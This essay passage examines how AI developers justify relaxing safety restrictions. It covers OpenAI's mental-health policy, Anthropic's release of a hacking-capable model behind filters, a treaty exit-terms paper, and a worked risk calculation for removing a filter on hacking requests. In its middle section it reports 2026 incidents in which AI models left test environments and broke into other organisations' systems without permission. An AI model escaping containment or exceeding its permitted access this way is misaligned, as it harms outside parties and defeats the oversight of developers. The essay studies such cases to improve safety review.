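OpenAI's stated basis for loosening ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions was new safeguards, not an absence of observed harm. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to the death. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax the restrictions in most cases. He said the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems, so the motive was at least partly to please users.

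Later that month OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The figure does not show that ChatGPT caused their distress, since any group as large as its user base includes many people in crisis. Finding an effect would require comparing users with similar people who do not use ChatGPT. OpenAI also reported that its updated model met the company's standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version.

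This was a real improvement, but on a test that OpenAI had designed and scored itself. The result would have been more convincing if OpenAI had published the test and the passing score before the announcement. Families and users filed seven more lawsuits in November, but these concerned earlier conversations, so they are evidence about the old safeguards, not the relaxation. In December OpenAI postponed one part of the plan, sexual content for adults, until the following year.

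Anthropic relaxed a limit much faster in 2026. In April it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their own software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

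Two months of use by chosen defenders could provide almost no evidence of what criminals would do with such a model, so the decision to release it had to depend on the safeguards. Competition may also have influenced the decision, since a seven-month lead loses its commercial value quickly, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. Because Fable runs on servers under Anthropic's control, the company can tighten the safeguards at any time, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, so the company evidently did not consider the months since June a sufficient reason to continue.

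### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's computer systems during testing. Mascellino reports that Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models left a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta also reported an incident. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the first break-in.

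Nobody can now defend lifting restrictions on these models by claiming that nothing bad has happened yet. Models have acted outside the limits their developers set, as people had long feared, and this has affected outsiders. One such incident is enough to refute a safety case that claims the test environment always contains the model. The incidents also count against the idea that developers would notice every danger in the laboratory before it reached anyone else.

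The incidents were small compared with the disasters people fear, but that is reassuring only if monitoring caught the models and stopped them. If the models stopped on their own once they had what they needed, treating the small scale as reassuring would repeat NASA's mistake with the O-ring damage.

The incidents do not show that the models had hostile goals. A model that pursued an assigned task without regard for its limits could break into the same system as one that was trying to escape, and investigators would need to study the model's reasoning and actions to determine which had happened. The incidents also provide little evidence about unrelated dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The failure rate is unknown without the number of runs. Four incidents in a thousand test runs would be alarming, while four in ten million would point to a rare fault, though even a rare fault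 matters when companies run models on that scale. Developers should therefore publish the number of runs along with the number of incidents.

The incidents have affected the argument about who should carry the burden of proof. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety requirements* (2026) reports that they prompted calls for tighter rules, and OpenAI made its own call about two months after the break-in. People can learn from such incidents only if developers keep reporting them, which is a reason to punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

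### Exit terms for an AI treaty

If governments agree to limit AI, they will need to decide how the limit ends. Finke looked at a group of existing treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit terms cover countries that want to leave early.

The paper describes a hypothetical treaty between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The parties would raise the cap as they met certain conditions. Finke rates possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties could verify them, how much freedom they leave each country, and how well they have worked before.

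| Condition for relaxing or leaving | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None; the treaty ends only if all parties agree | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
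| Progress in preparedness, such as safety research | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body proposes the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke calls an absence of incidents weak evidence for relaxing the treaty, because it is far from clear that development without the cap would be as safe as development under it. Any incidents would come from models that the treaty allows, but the parties would be deciding whether to allow stronger ones, and harms that only stronger models can cause would not have appeared yet. The "medium" rating for accuracy therefore seems generous.

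The "high" rating for verifiability is also doubtful. Finke notes that it may be unclear whether to attribute an incident to the AI system, its user or its manufacturer. The AI Risk Repository, a public database, counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. The parties would never relax a treaty that required no incidents at all, so they would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to count. People could also cause incidents on purpose to keep the treaty in place, or hide them to end it.

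Only progress in preparedness gets a high rating for accuracy, but nobody has written a definition of it that governments could adopt today. Finke suggests several partial definitions, including an AI system that meets a stated level of capability and gives no harmful output under sustained attack, and a system whose outputs researchers can fully explain from its internal workings. Meeting any one of these definitions would remove some dangers but leave others, such as sudden mass unemployment.

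Finke therefore recommends a five-year treaty that sets up an organisation at the start to propose the conditions. These must cover catastrophic misuse, catastrophic effects on society and AI systems that escape control. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the treaty for two more years or end it. A country could withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a leading data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

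Using the five years to write better conditions makes sense, since the parties know too little to write them now. But if they still disagree at the end and an extension needs everyone's consent, one country can end the cap by refusing. That puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep it. For a harm that may be irreversible, it would be safer to keep the cap for a fixed further period unless the parties vote to lift it. Some countries might then refuse to sign, so negotiators may have to accept the weaker consent rule to get a treaty at all.

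### Reviewing a filter on hacking requests

The review's questions are easier to apply to a smaller limit. Suppose a company offers a powerful model to the public but passes any request for help with serious hacking to a weaker one. After six months without a major attack traced to the model, the company proposes to remove the filter for everyone. The figures here are invented, but a reviewer would need real ones.

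The company should carry the burden of proof, because it holds the usage records and test results, and because the victims of an attack would mostly be other people. In the earlier example, removing the filter is worth $500 million a year, mainly to programmers who could find and repair flaws faster, and a major attack would cost $50 billion, so the risk of an attack from removing the filter must be below 1% a year. If a dangerous model without the filter would have a 10% chance a year of enabling such an attack, the reviewer must be more than 90% sure that the model isn't dangerous before approving the removal.

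Suppose the reviewer starts out 80% sure that the model is safe. The filter stops nine attacks in ten, so even a dangerous model would have had a 0.5% chance of enabling an attack in six months. The clean record therefore lowers the probability of danger from 20% to 19.9%. The millions of ordinary conversations make no difference, because the harm could have occurred in hardly any of them.

The chance of detection is hard to judge too. Investigators of an attack may never learn which model the attackers used, and some intruders stay hidden for months, so a lack of observed harm in recent months is even weaker evidence of safety. But the company can see the requests that the filter stopped. If outside experts examine a sample and find many serious attempts, the filter has been preventing harm. If they find almost none, either few people are making serious attempts or the filter is missing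 them, and the company can find out which by submitting test requests.

The record also reflects the weaker model, because users who asked for serious hacking help got that model. The stronger one was therefore rarely in a position to do the damage. If the company updated the stronger model during the six months, part of the record describes an earlier version.

A direct test would be far more useful. The company could give outside testers the unfiltered model in a sealed copy of a realistic network and see how much more they achieve with it than with the weaker model. If such a test would expose a dangerous model 80% of the time and a safe model would always pass, a pass would lower the probability of danger from 19.9% to about 4.7%. The expected risk would then be about 0.5% a year, below the 1% threshold. The company would have to wait about 80 years with the filter still on to get just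 under that threshold from the clean record alone.

Even if the model passes, the company should first give access only to security professionals whose identity and employer it has checked. Who the users are matters more than how many there are, because one attacker could cause the whole loss. These professionals also gain the most from unfiltered help. Their safe use of the model would be little evidence of what criminals would do with it, so the company would need new tests of what an ill-intentioned user could achieve before opening access further.

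The permission should name the model version and end when the company replaces that version. The company should restore the filter at once if investigators trace a serious intrusion to the model, or if outside reviewers stop receiving usage records. It can do so within minutes while the model runs on its own servers, but not if it publishes the model for download.

Rivals may meanwhile release equally capable models without a filter. Finke estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by about seven months, so this could happen soon. The filter would then protect people less, and the company might reasonably drop it for that reason. It should say so openly, because the filter's loss of usefulness is not evidence that the model is safe.
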